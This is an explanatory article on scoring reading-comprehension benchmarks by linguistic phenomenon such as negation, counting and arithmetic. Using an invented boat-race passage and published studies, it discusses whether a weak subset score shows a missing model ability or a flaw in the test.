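# Error analysis by linguistic phenomenon in reading-comprehension benchmarks

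## What a score by linguistic phenomenon is

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a set of texts with questions about them, which researchers use to measure how well a computer system understands what it reads. The usual result is one number, such as the share of questions the system answers correctly. In error analysis by linguistic phenomenon, researchers label each question with the features of language or reasoning it involves, such as negation or counting, and report a separate score for each label. A system that scores 86% overall may score 62% on the questions that involve counting.

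A developer who sees an overall score of 86% knows that the system fails on about one question in seven, but not which ones. Separate scores for each phenomenon seem to provide that information, though they are much harder to interpret correctly than to compute.

### The task and its forms

Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, define the task as follows: given a passage and a question, return an answer. Each entry in a benchmark is therefore a passage, a question and an expected answer. The expected answer, which the benchmark counts as correct, is the gold answer. Here is an invented passage, short enough to keep in mind:

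> The Heron, the Plover, the Tern and the Gannet set off together down the river on Saturday. The Heron finished in 42 minutes, the Plover in 47 and the Gannet in 55. The Tern ran onto the bank below the mill and stuck there until Sunday. Only the Heron and the Tern carried a radio. On Monday the bank in Church Lane lent the Tern's owner £300 for repairs.

Benchmarks differ in how a system has to answer a question such as "Which boat was the fastest?", for which the gold answer is "the Heron". In span selection, the system marks a continuous stretch of the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known benchmark of this form, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. In multiple choice, the system picks from a list of options, which here might be the four boats. In free answer, it writes its own answer, which can include words and numbers that are not in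 the passage. Some benchmarks delete a word or phrase from a sentence and ask the system to fill the gap.

Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in their survey *QA Dataset Explosion*, note that span selection makes scoring easy because few answers are acceptable, but limits the questions to those whose answers appear in the text. Free-form answers remove that limit, but then the gold answer is probably not the only correct one. They also warn against confusing the answer format with the reasoning a question requires, since two span-selection benchmarks can pose quite different problems.

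Systems divide similarly into extractive and generative models. An extractive model can only select a stretch of the passage. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci (2020), in *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, built three such models on top of the language models in their title. For every word of the input, the model estimates whether the answer starts there and whether it ends there, then outputs the stretch in between. A further component can replace that stretch, but only with "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". Generative models, such as today's large language models, write their answers piece by piece and can produce any text.

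For some questions, this difference alone determines whether a model can give the right answer. In an example from Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci, the relevant text mentions "a poor man Ti, his son Dicky and their alien dog CJ7", and the question is how many characters there are. An extractive model can answer "three" only if that word appears in the passage.

### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways that later benchmarks also use. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a gold answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 measures word overlap with a gold answer, so it gives partial credit.

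Take the question "Where is the bank that the Tern hit?", with the gold answer "below the mill", and suppose that a system answers "on the bank below the mill". Without the articles, the gold answer has two words (below, mill) and the system's answer has four (on, bank, below, mill). The two are not identical, so exact match is 0. For F1, two numbers come first:

- precision, the share of the system's words that occur in the gold answer: 2/4 = 0.5
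- recall, the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the system's answer: 2/2 = 1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. If a question has several gold answers, its score is the highest F1 against any of them. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions.

Most people would accept the system's answer, so both scores are too low here. People's answers can be scored too low in the same way. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people's answers against those of other people, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatched answers differed only in how much of a phrase they included, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and few were real disagreements.

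String matching penalises generative models more, because they phrase their answers freely. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, ran eight of them on four benchmarks, including DROP, which centres on counting and arithmetic. Two of the researchers judged 1,288 of the answers by hand. Exact match correlated with the human judgements at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best of three language models used as judges reached 0.85. One of the eight models, Llama 3.1 70B, had no exact matches in this sample, often because it wrote something like "93.5%" where the gold answer was "93.5". Such mismatches collect where the gold answers are bare numbers, so they would lower a score for counting questions more than a score for questions about names.

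### Where the tags come from

Many of the labels come from a related task, natural language inference (NLI). The system gets two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (Al Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi, 2025) gives the premise "I enjoy research work", which entails "I like reading research papers", contradicts "I hate research" and neither entails nor contradicts "I like ice cream".

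Rogers and colleagues point out that answering a reading-comprehension question amounts to judging a relation of this kind, with the passage and question as the premise and a candidate answer as the conclusion. For example, "The Heron was the fastest boat" follows from the passage above, and "The Gannet was the fastest boat" contradicts it.

NLI examples are short, so it is fairly easy to write one whose label depends on a chosen feature of language. FraCaS, a set of 346 problems from 1996, grouped its examples under headings such as negation, comparatives and quantifiers ("all", "some", "no"). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wrote about 1,100 diagnostic examples for *GLUE*, a benchmark that combines several language tasks, and based their list of phenomena loosely on FraCaS. They looked for sentences that could easily show a given phenomenon, edited each one lightly to make a pair, and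 labelled the pair in both directions. One pair, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird", is tagged for quantifiers and double negation. Schlegel and colleagues then adapted this scheme to reading comprehension.

The GLUE examples are meant to display particular phenomena, but reading-comprehension questions usually come from crowdworkers or school examinations and are tagged afterwards. Al Jallad and colleagues found no standard set of phenomena and no convention for naming them. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) uses 40 types of tag under five main classes.

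### Six questions and their tags

A phenomenon here is a feature of language or reasoning that a question may involve. A tag labels an example as involving a phenomenon. The examples with a given tag form a subset, and two subsets overlap if they share an example. Six questions on the boat race illustrate the phenomena, with gold answers in brackets.

1. "Which boat did not finish?" (the Tern). This is negation: the answer depends on something's not being the case. The reader has to set aside the three boats with finishing times and take the one that is left.
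2. "Which boat was the fastest?" (the Heron). A superlative asks for the item at one end of a scale. The reader compares three times and picks the smallest, since the fastest boat has the lowest number.
3. "How many boats set off?" (4). Counting means finding the number of things that the text mentions without giving the total. Here the reader has to collect the names and count them.
4. "How many minutes after the Heron did the Gannet finish?" (13). Arithmetic makes a new number out of numbers in the text. The reader subtracts 42 from 55, having noticed that the boats set off together.
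5. "Where is the bank that the Tern hit?" (below the mill). This is lexical ambiguity, one word with more than one meaning. The reader must take "bank" as the edge of the river and ignore the lender in Church Lane.
6. "How many boats did not carry a radio?" (2). This question combines negation with counting. The reader first works out which boats are outside the pair with radios, and then counts them.

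Context length is a different sort of phenomenon because it is a property of the text rather than the question. If the same five sentences appeared in the middle of a 300-page history of the sailing club, all six questions would get a long-context tag in addition to their existing tags.

The numbers 4, 13 and 2 appear nowhere in the passage, so an extractive model would fail questions 3, 4 and 6 however well it understood the race.

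Whether a question gets a tag can also depend on the wording of the passage. Schlegel and colleagues do not give a question any reasoning tag if the passage states the answer outright. If the passage had opened with "Four boats set off", question 3 would have required only looking up the answer, so it would have had no reasoning tag.

Schemes also define their categories differently. For Schlegel and colleagues, negation means that the reader has to negate information in the passage, so question 1 qualifies. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci use the label for answers that fall within the scope of a word such as "not" in the passage. Question 1 would not qualify, because the sentence about the Tern contains no such word. The problem is worse with "lexical ambiguity", a heading that Schlegel and colleagues use for matters such as what a pronoun refers to, not for words with several meanings.

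Question 6 belongs to both the negation subset and the counting subset, so a wrong answer lowers both scores. Such overlap is common. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of their questions by hand, and the shares of the five categories add up to about 126%. The four broad categories in Wang and colleagues' diagnostic set have 1,440 entries in total, for about 1,100 examples. Rogers and colleagues think overlap is unavoidable because any question depends on many linguistic features at once, and they doubt that anyone can reliably say which one is central.

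### The table, and the question it raises

Suppose now that a benchmark has 1,000 questions like these and that a system produces the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Subset | Questions | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 86% |
| Negation | 120 | 80% |
| Superlatives | 100 | 88% |
| Counting | 150 | 62% |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 79% |
| Lexical ambiguity | 50 | 86% |
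| Long context | 200 | 85% |

The subsets do not add up to 1,000, because some questions have no tag and others have two or more. The table does not show how many of the 120 negation questions are also counting questions.

Published tables look much the same. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci report results on 7,983 questions from CoQA, a benchmark in which the questions about a passage form a conversation. Their 14 subsets have 20,434 entries in total, more than two and a half per question. The extractive model built on RoBERTa had an F1 of 81.2 overall, 72.9 on negation, and 40.1 on the 128 questions whose answer is a whole number from 1 to 5.

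Wang and colleagues recommend using their diagnostic set to compare different models on the same category, rather than one model across categories, because the mix of examples in each category is somewhat arbitrary. Under this advice, a reader would not conclude that a system cannot count just because its lowest score is in counting.

An early breakdown of SQuAD by answer type shows why the caution is sensible. Rajpurkar and colleagues' simple statistical model had an F1 of 72.1% on dates and 31.2% on verb phrases. People also did worse on verb phrases, scoring 82.4% against 93.9% on dates. Part of the model's drop may therefore come from the questions, or from gold answers whose exact boundaries are subjective. But the model's drop was much larger than the human one, so the human drop does not explain all of it.

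A low score in one row can be interpreted in three ways. The first is that the system lacks the ability the tag describes, so 62% on counting is a sign that it counts badly. The second is that the test is flawed, for instance because its gold answers are wrong or its metric rejects good ones. The third is that the score alone cannot show what causes the errors, because counting questions differ from the others in more than counting. On this view, only changing one feature of a question while holding everything else fixed can show the cause.

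## The view that a weak subset shows a missing ability

A system that scores 86% overall and 62% on counting questions probably counts badly. If counting had nothing to do with its errors, it would score about the same on counting questions as on the others, apart from chance. The simplest explanation for a large gap is that these questions require something the system cannot do. Researchers can test this explanation by supplying the missing ability and checking whether the gap shrinks.

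Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci built their 2020 study of CoQA around that prediction. CoQA has about 127,000 questions on 8,399 passages from sources such as children's stories, school examinations, news and Wikipedia. Each model received the passage, the latest questions and answers about it, and the current question. The three underlying language models were BERT; RoBERTa, which was trained on about ten times as much text as BERT; and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

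### How the CoQA study sorted its questions

The two researchers looked for likely sources of difficulty in earlier research and in BERT's own errors, then wrote an automatic rule for each. Several rules use the rationale, the part of the passage that contains the answer and the context needed to find it. Two subsets depend on semantic roles, or who did what to whom. For example, the question "Who led the Bolsheviks?" puts the leader first, while the passage puts him last, in "the Bolsheviks led by Lenin".

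| Subset | Rule for including a question | RoBERTa F1 | BERT F1 | DistilBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | none | 81.2 | 76.9 | 66.6 |
| Answer from 1 to 5 | the gold answer is a whole number in this range | 40.1 | 41.9 | 36.8 |
| Numerical answer | the question's wording calls for a number | 76.4 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Negation | a trained detector places the answer within the scope of a negation | 72.9 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
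| "Yes" | the gold answer is "yes" | 89.5 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
| "No" | the gold answer is "no" | 85.9 | 77.3 | 71.4 |
| Antonyms | the rationale has an opposite of a word in the question, according to the dictionary database WordNet | 82.3 | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| Sentiment | a classifier assigns different sentiments to the question and the rationale's sentence | 83.0 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Text order | the answer comes later in the passage than the previous answer | 81.8 | 77.2 | 67.2 |
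| Same role order | the question and the passage give the semantic roles in the same order | 83.5 | 78.5 | 70.0 |
| Different role order | they give the roles in different orders | 80.7 | 76.4 | 65.8 |
| Person | the question's wording calls for a person | 83.2 | 77.4 | 64.2 |
| Location | the wording calls for a place | 83.6 | 80.8 | 65.4 |
| Other entity | the wording calls for some other entity | 83.1 | 79.4 | 70.0 |
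| Surprising name | BERT gives a name in the rationale a probability below 0.00005 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 58.9 |

All three models did worst on answers from 1 to 5. On negation, they scored 8 to 10 points below their overall scores. Some of the wrong answers closely fit the diagnosis of a missing ability. In one passage, something looks like a bird's belly but is not one, and it turns out to be a floating bottle. Asked what looked like a bird's belly, a model that overlooks "not" answers "a bird's belly". This was the more common kind of error on negation.

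The subset of surprising names came from a similar case. In a children's story, some cereal is leading a race across a bowl of milk. Asked to name a good swimmer, BERT chose a human character from the start of the story. When Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci replaced "cereal" with "Mark", BERT answered correctly. This result is better evidence than any score in the table because they changed only one word of the story.

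Other rows are less convincing. The researchers take the gap between "yes" and "no" as a further sign of trouble with negation, but all three models scored higher on "no" questions than overall. The researchers also read through the sentiment subset and found that most of its questions could be answered without judging sentiment.

### Teaching and retesting

A low score could have many causes, so Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci add a second condition. If a model does badly on questions that require certain knowledge, and improves after explicitly learning that knowledge, they count this as evidence that the original model lacked it. This condition rules out some other causes, such as wrong gold answers, which teaching the model about negation would not correct.

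They first gave each model five extra outputs, the numbers 1 to 5, which it could choose instead of a stretch of the passage. Then they trained four versions of this extended model, each with one extra task. The negation version had to label every word of the input as inside or outside the scope of a negation, and they trained it on this task and the CoQA questions together. The other three tasks concerned semantic roles, negative sentiment, and whether a word came after the previous answer. For a fifth version, they added 5,880 training examples in which a more predictable name replaced a surprising one. Finally, they combined the versions into an ensemble, which takes each answer from the most confident version.

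BERT's result on negation is the study's best evidence for the view. With the five extra outputs but no lesson on negation, BERT had an F1 of 69.7 on the negation subset. With the lesson, it scored 79.7, while its overall score barely moved, from 76.9 to 77.0. One would expect this pattern if BERT had been missing a specific ability.

The same training did not improve RoBERTa's score (73.5 before, 73.0 after) and barely improved DistilBERT's (58.0 before, 58.3 after). These results don't establish whether the models lacked the ability. RoBERTa may already have had the knowledge and failed for some other reason, or the training may have failed to teach it. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci lean towards a missing ability because RoBERTa made many of the same mistakes as BERT. But this argument relies on the low score, which the retest was supposed to supplement.

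Some lessons also raised scores on phenomena they did not obviously address. The lesson on semantic roles raised BERT's score on antonyms by 6.5 points. The lesson on negation raised its score on surprising names by 3.9 points, while the extra training on names raised it by only 1.1. The researchers suggest that attention to sentence structure makes BERT less biased towards prominent names. This is possible, but if a lesson on one phenomenon can raise the score on another, a rise is weaker evidence of which ability was missing. The study gives a single score for each model and subset, with no margin of error, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

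Most of the reported gain on semantic roles may come from an error in the published table. After the lesson, BERT scored 78.6 on questions with a different role order and 75.8 on those with the same order. Every other version of BERT scored higher on the same-order questions, so the two figures may have been swapped. If they were, the lesson raised the score on its target subset by 0.1 points.

### The gain of 42.1 points

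The largest gain in the study is on answers from 1 to 5, where the ensemble raised RoBERTa's score from 40.1 to 82.2. Most of that gain has little to do with linguistic knowledge. The original model was extractive, and Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci say that such a model cannot count. The five extra outputs alone raised the score to 68.8, which accounts for 28.7 of the 42.1 points.

A person who could answer only by underlining words in the passage would fail the same questions. The original score of 40.1 therefore reflected the output format and could not show whether RoBERTa was able to count. The improvement doesn't show this either, because the new outputs gave the model both a way to answer such questions and practice on them.

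DistilBERT received the same five outputs, but its score rose only from 36.8 to 37.0, so having a way to answer was not enough. Either it could not count or it failed to learn to use the new outputs. RoBERTa was also still 13 points below its overall score after the change. A missing ability may explain what is left, but that is much less than the original gap suggested.

The other 13.4 points came with the ensemble, but they may be unreliable because RoBERTa's ensemble row looks like a mistake in the table. Its scores all fall between 81.7 and 83.9, although the original model's ranged from 40.1 to 89.5. The ensemble scored 81.7 on "yes" questions, while every version in it scored at least 88.6. The overall score also seems inconsistent with the others. To reach 83.9 overall with 82.6 on the text-order subset, the ensemble would need about 91.5 on the remaining seventh of the questions,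 where the original model scored about 78. DistilBERT's ensemble row varies just as little, but BERT's looks normal. BERT's ensemble scored 62.2 on answers from 1 to 5, slightly less than the 63.5 that BERT reached with the five outputs alone.

The ensembles also raised overall F1 by 2.2 to 2.7 points. Combining several models often improves scores regardless of what they have learned, and the study has no ensemble of plain models for comparison.

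All these scores are now out of date, though the method of teaching and retesting has lasted better. Even at the time, another team had reported 89.5 for an extractive RoBERTa model on CoQA, and Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci attributed the difference to a larger version of RoBERTa. Today's generative models don't have the format problem.

### What an improvement can prove

A year before the CoQA study, Liu, Schwartz and Smith's *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of improvement. They took models that failed on a specially built test set and trained them further on a few examples from it. If this closed the performance gap between that set and the original test, and the model still did well on the original, they attributed the failure to a lack of variety in the original training data. They attributed it to the model only if the gap remained.

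The two readings are compatible because "missing ability" can mean either that a model's training never required the ability or that a model of that design cannot acquire it. BERT's 10 points on negation are evidence for the first explanation and, if anything, against the second. A developer would want to know which applies, since the first calls for more data and the second for a different model.

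Liu and colleagues also found an improvement that involved no substantial new ability. One of their natural language inference test sets was meant to require numerical reasoning. After training on 100 examples, a model called ESIM closed the entire gap, though it got worse on the original test. It is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. The test set was so regular that three simple rules were enough to exceed 80% accuracy. Over a third of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label.

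A convincing retest therefore needs comparison questions that the added training should not affect. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used questions that come close to this. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to tell whether one sentence follows another when the second may have had a "not" added or removed. Then they tested the models on CondaQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark about negation in which crowdworkers also rewrote each passage without the negation. The smaller RoBERTa model gained 7.7 points on the original passages and 15.5 on the rewritten ones. The larger RoBERTa model gained 4.5 points on the original passages and 1.5 on the rewritten ones.

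The smaller model gained most where the negation had been removed, and Rezaei and Blanco conclude that their training helps with more than negation. The comparison is imperfect, because the questions still concern the statement that used to be negated, and noticing that a "not" is absent may draw on the same ability as interpreting one.

Another useful control is an equally large training set chosen on some other basis. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) includes this control, though in mathematics rather than reading. A larger language model read a small model's poor solutions and listed the skills missing from them. The researchers then chose 9,500 training examples that used those skills. For comparison, they chose sets of the same size by difficulty or by similarity to the questions the small model had trouble with. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, started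 at 44.0% on the MATH benchmark and reached 51.5% with examples selected by skill, compared with 45.6% with difficult examples and 46.0% with similar ones.

This is good evidence that models have specific gaps which specific training can fill. But the diagnosis came from the models' solutions, and tagging the questions might not have revealed the same gaps. In one case, the model handled the geometry of an ellipse question correctly but then failed to solve an equation. A developer who went by the question's topic would have trained the model on more ellipse questions.

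Subset scores can guide training too. *EvalTree* (2025) grouped benchmark questions by the ability they test and collected training data for the groups on which a model scored poorly. This data improved the model more than data collected in other ways.

### Weaknesses that different models share

If some feature of language is hard for models in general, models of different sizes and designs should do poorly on questions with that feature. *A linguistically-motivated evaluation methodology for unraveling model's abilities in reading comprehension tasks* (Antoine, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) tested this with semantic frames. A frame describes a typical kind of situation, such as lending. In "the bank in Church Lane lent the Tern's owner £300 for repairs", the word "lent" triggers the frame, and the lender, the borrower, the money and the purpose are its arguments.

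The researchers used 1,785 French questions, each written around a frame that annotators had marked in the passage. Of the six models kept in the comparison, four had between 335 million and 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the other two, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5, were much larger. People judged the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, so a difference in wording did not count as an error. For each of seven factors, the researchers split the questions into a harder and an easier group and compared the scores. The table gives the difference in points out of 100, and a negative number means that the models scored lower on the supposedly harder group.

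| Factor: what should make a question harder | Four smaller models | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frame is rare in the training questions | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reader must work out what a pronoun or similar phrase refers to | −15 to −6 | −2 | −2 |
| The trigger is a noun rather than a verb | −1 to 0 | −2 | 0 |
| The question does not repeat the passage's trigger | −3 to −2 | −2 | +1 |
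| The answer is far from the trigger in the sentence structure | −4 to −1 | −2 | −1 |
| The frame has at most two arguments in the passage | −4 to −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Many different words can trigger the frame | −5 to −1 | −1 | −2 |

Antoine and colleagues found the last two factors the most reliable across models. Rarity in the training questions made almost no difference, and the effect of noun triggers was not statistically significant for any model. Reference had the largest effect on the smaller models, but it was significant for only two of them, T5 and MT5. Because only 6% of the questions required it, even a real effect would be hard to confirm.

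The two reliable factors also carried over to English. On 1,000 questions from the benchmark NaturalQA, 48 models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points when the frame had few arguments and 3.2 when it had many possible triggers. GPT-3.5 assigned these frames, and in a check of 50 questions it was fully right on 57% and wrong on 25%. Such errors would usually make a difference look smaller, so the real losses may be larger.

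The same features go with lower scores in so many models that the view has respectable support, but the effects are small, and there is another possible explanation for the effect of having few arguments. Antoine and colleagues' examples of questions with few arguments include "What's hidden?" and "When do the Russians attack?" In a passage with several attacks, the second question could have several defensible answers. Of the questions on which all six models gave different answers, 80% had few arguments, compared with 52% of those on which all six agreed. We would expect such disagreement from models that share a weakness, but also from careful readers of a vague question.

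The researchers concluded that handling such features would take more than larger models, but recent results on a related task make this look too pessimistic. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish the frames that the same verb evokes in different sentences. For example, leaving a bank after a chat means walking out of the building, while leaving it at sixty suggests retirement. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% and GPT-5 scored 99.1%, compared with 96.3% for people.

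Size made a large difference, and so did thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before answering. The small model Qwen3.5-2B scored 48.5% without thinking and 80.3% with it, and the 27-billion-parameter version reached 98.6%. These results show that large models can now distinguish frames very well, but the questions were multiple-choice and about single sentences, so the French questions may still be hard.

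### Predicting failures on new questions

If a weak score reveals a missing ability, it should predict failure on questions the model has not yet seen. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest current case for the view on this basis. It uses 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning, instead of tags that are either present or absent. A language model rates how much of each a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers collected these ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and used the results of 15 language models to work out how much of each demand a model can meet.

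A model whose logical reasoning is at level 2 should then fail a question that demands level 4, however good it is at everything else. Predictors trained on these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than predictors that used the question text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. A table of subset scores cannot predict success on individual questions this way, because it does not separate easy counting questions from hard ones.

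Zhou and colleagues call this causal explanation, but prediction alone can't justify that claim. A scale may predict failure only because it correlates with the real cause. They do account for some of these confounds by also rating how unusual a question is, how much work it bundles together and how hard it is to guess. For example, ten easy additions marked as a single question demand no more arithmetic ability than one, but a model is more likely to get the question wrong because it has ten chances to make a mistake.

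## The view that a weak subset shows a fault in the test

The gap between 62% on counting and 86% overall may come from faults in the test. Wrong gold answers or a strict scoring program may have lowered the counting score, or the overall score may be too high because many of the other questions are easy to guess. In either case, a developer who tried to improve the system's counting would be working on the wrong problem.

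### Questions with shortcuts

One SQuAD question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains a single date, November 2014, so a system that reads only the word "When" in the question can find the answer. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 12 benchmarks, using two neural systems of the time.

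They tested two shortcuts. The first was to give the trained system only the opening words of each question. Given two words, it still scored at least 0.5 on 22% of the SQuAD questions. The second was to find the sentence in the passage that shared the most words with the question and check whether it contained the answer. It did for 76% of SQuAD questions, and the system had an F1 of 80.6 on those and 66.4 on the rest.

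A question counted as hard if neither shortcut worked, meaning that the system scored zero with two words and the answer was outside the most similar sentence. Scores on the hard questions were much lower in almost every benchmark. The table shows F1 for the first three and accuracy for the others.

| Benchmark | Share of questions that are hard | Score on all questions | Score on hard questions | Score from guessing |
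|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 16% | 77.2 | 45.2 | – |
| NewsQA | 30% | 56.4 | 40.9 | – |
| QAngaroo | 37% | 49.3 | 2.6 | – |
| RACE | 59% | 42.7 | 23.5 | 25 |
| MCTest | 62% | 34.3 | 4.3 | 25 |
| MCScript | 27% | 75.5 | 28.7 | 50 |

These drops exaggerate the effect of shortcuts. In the multiple-choice benchmarks, the system did worse than random guessing on the hard questions. The way those questions were selected can explain this, but a lack of shortcuts can't. The hard group contains only questions that the same system had already got wrong when given only two words, and the system often gave the same wrong answer after reading the rest.

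The researchers also examined 720 questions by hand, without knowing which were hard. In 10 of the 12 benchmarks, the hard questions more often required background knowledge, and in 10 they more often required combining several sentences. So the split does pick out harder reading to some extent, but it also picks out broken questions. In the hard part of the QAngaroo sample, the passage did not reasonably give the answer to 43% of the questions, and another 20% were ambiguous.

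Tags can unintentionally separate questions in the same way. A question about a date often has only one or two candidate answers in the passage, whereas the answer to a counting question may not appear there at all. Part of the gap between the two subsets would then come from lucky guesses about dates. This may partly explain why the score was much higher on dates than on verb phrases in the early SQuAD breakdown.

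### Removing what a skill requires

A year later, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, asked whether questions require the skills they seem to test. For each of 12 skills, they removed or scrambled the text features it depends on. If even one model answers a question correctly both before and after the change, the question can be solved without that skill. They tested the large version of BERT on 10 benchmarks.

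| Change to the text | Average change in score | Change on CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Drop logical words such as "not", "every" and "if" | −1.3% | −0.9% |
| Replace numbers with random ones | −2.8% | −1.9% |
| Drop personal and possessive pronouns | −0.9% | −1.2% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | −4.6% | −6.8% |
| Keep only content words, dropping words such as "the" and "of" | −10.8% | −21.3% |
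| Shuffle the words within each sentence | −21.5% | −31.6% |

The changes are relative to the original score, so CoQA's −0.9% is a fall from 77.4 to 76.7. Removing every "not" barely lowered BERT's score. But the averages cover all questions, and very few may depend on a "not", so the result doesn't show that negation questions fail to test negation.

An audit by Schlegel and colleagues suggests that few benchmark questions require negation. In samples of 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, they found that negation was necessary for 4% in DROP, 4% in ReCoRD, 2% in HotpotQA and none in the other three. In the 2019 study, dropping logical words lowered the HotpotQA score by 2.3%. That is about the loss one would expect if only the negation questions depended on those words, although the 2% figure for HotpotQA is based on a single question.

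Rarity also makes the subset score less reliable. If 2% of questions need negation, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 20 of them, and each is worth 5 points of the subset's score. Tagging every question with a "not" nearby would make the subset larger, but most of it may test something other than negation.

Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge that a model's failure after a change doesn't prove that the question requires the skill, because another model might have answered it without that skill. The method also provides no information about questions the model got wrong before the change, which are the ones that make a subset weak. It is therefore more useful for questioning a high score than for explaining a low one.

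People can't always use the shortcuts that models use. The researchers took 20 questions that BERT had answered correctly from RACE, a set of English exam questions. When they shuffled the words of each passage, people could find grounds for an answer to 30% of the questions, while BERT still got 75% right. BERT had probably picked up patterns in the answer options.

Word matching also makes the relevant sentence easy to find. Schlegel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out the sentences needed for the answer, using five features such as how many words a sentence shares with the question. It did best on DROP, with an F1 of 66%, against 26% on HotpotQA and 11% on MS MARCO. A DROP question may thus require real arithmetic but little searching. A system that fails it is more likely to have trouble using the numbers than finding them, so in this respect the audit makes low scores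 on DROP easier to interpret.

### Wrong and unclear gold answers

Schlegel and colleagues also checked the gold answers. They called an answer wrong if the passage contained a correct answer that contradicted it. They called it debatable if, for instance, the passage offered several plausible answers or a more precise one. The share of wrong or debatable answers was 46% in MS MARCO, 42% in NewsQA, 38% in MultiRC, 26% in HotpotQA, 10% in DROP and 8% in ReCoRD. The individual percentages are rough because one researcher did the labelling and a second repeated only a fifth of it, though the two agreed reasonably well.

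Two of their examples of wrong gold answers involve arithmetic. In one, a project has cost $1.2 billion and will cost at least $2.9 billion more. The question asks for the project's cost, and the gold answer is $2.9 billion instead of $4.1 billion. In the other, a passage recommends cooking pork for 25 minutes per pound, and the question asks how long 6 pounds will take. The gold answer is "unanswerable", although 6 × 25 is 150 minutes. In both cases the annotator left out the calculation, so a system that does it gets no credit. Such errors would lower arithmetic scores most for the systems that are best at arithmetic.

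As systems improve, faults like these account for a larger share of the errors. In *Bend but Don't Break?*, Pugaliya, Route and colleagues (2019) ran four models on four benchmarks and read 100 answers marked completely wrong for each combination. On SQuAD, 11% of these answers from BERT were factually correct, compared with 3% to 7% from the three weaker models. On another benchmark, a model gave the length of a car loan as "5 years", where the gold answer was "60-month".

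By 2025, most of the errors that strong models made on some benchmarks were of this kind. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned 15 older benchmarks, or samples from them, to produce what they call platinum versions. They gave each question to several leading language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected the gold answer if nothing else was wrong, and removed questions that contradicted themselves, allowed several plausible answers or lacked necessary information. For reading comprehension, they also listed alternative correct answers. The three reading benchmarks each started with 250 randomly chosen questions.

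| Benchmark | Questions removed | Gold answers corrected | Share of model errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| DROP | 41 | 6 | 77% |

Differences in wording such as "five" and "5" do not explain these shares, because the researchers had a language model accept equivalent answers when they scored the original versions. But the procedure is biased towards blaming the benchmark, because the reviewers looked only at questions that some model had missed. A doubtful question was therefore removed from the sample if it had caused an error, but usually kept if it had not. On the other hand, the reviewers could not find faults that had led every model to give the same wrong answer as the gold label.

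Wrong gold answers are much rarer here than unclear questions. Two of the six wrong gold answers in DROP concern lengths of time. A trade fair ran for six days, from 17 to 22 November, but the gold answer was 5. Prisoners died on 10 October, 11 days after a battle ended on 29 September, but the gold answer was 12. Schlegel and colleagues found that 68% of their DROP sample required arithmetic, broadly defined to include counting. At that rate, about 170 of the 250 questions would require it. If all six wrong answers were among those 170, they would lower the score on that subset by about 3.5 points, much less than the invented gap of 24 points for counting.

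### How a negation subset fills with nonsense

SQuAD 2.0 lost the most questions because of how it was built. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD to test whether systems know when to abstain. Crowdworkers wrote up to five for each paragraph, using existing questions as inspiration. The quickest way to write one is to insert a negation. Of 100 new questions the researchers inspected, 9 had an added or removed negation word, and 7 were answerable.

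Some of these questions make sense. For a passage about several hospital pharmacies that have outsourced risky preparations, a worker asked which pharmacy functions "have never been outsourced", and the right response is that the answer isn't in the passage. Others don't make sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which Vendrow and colleagues found and traced to an original SQuAD question in which a worker had replaced "is" with "isn't".

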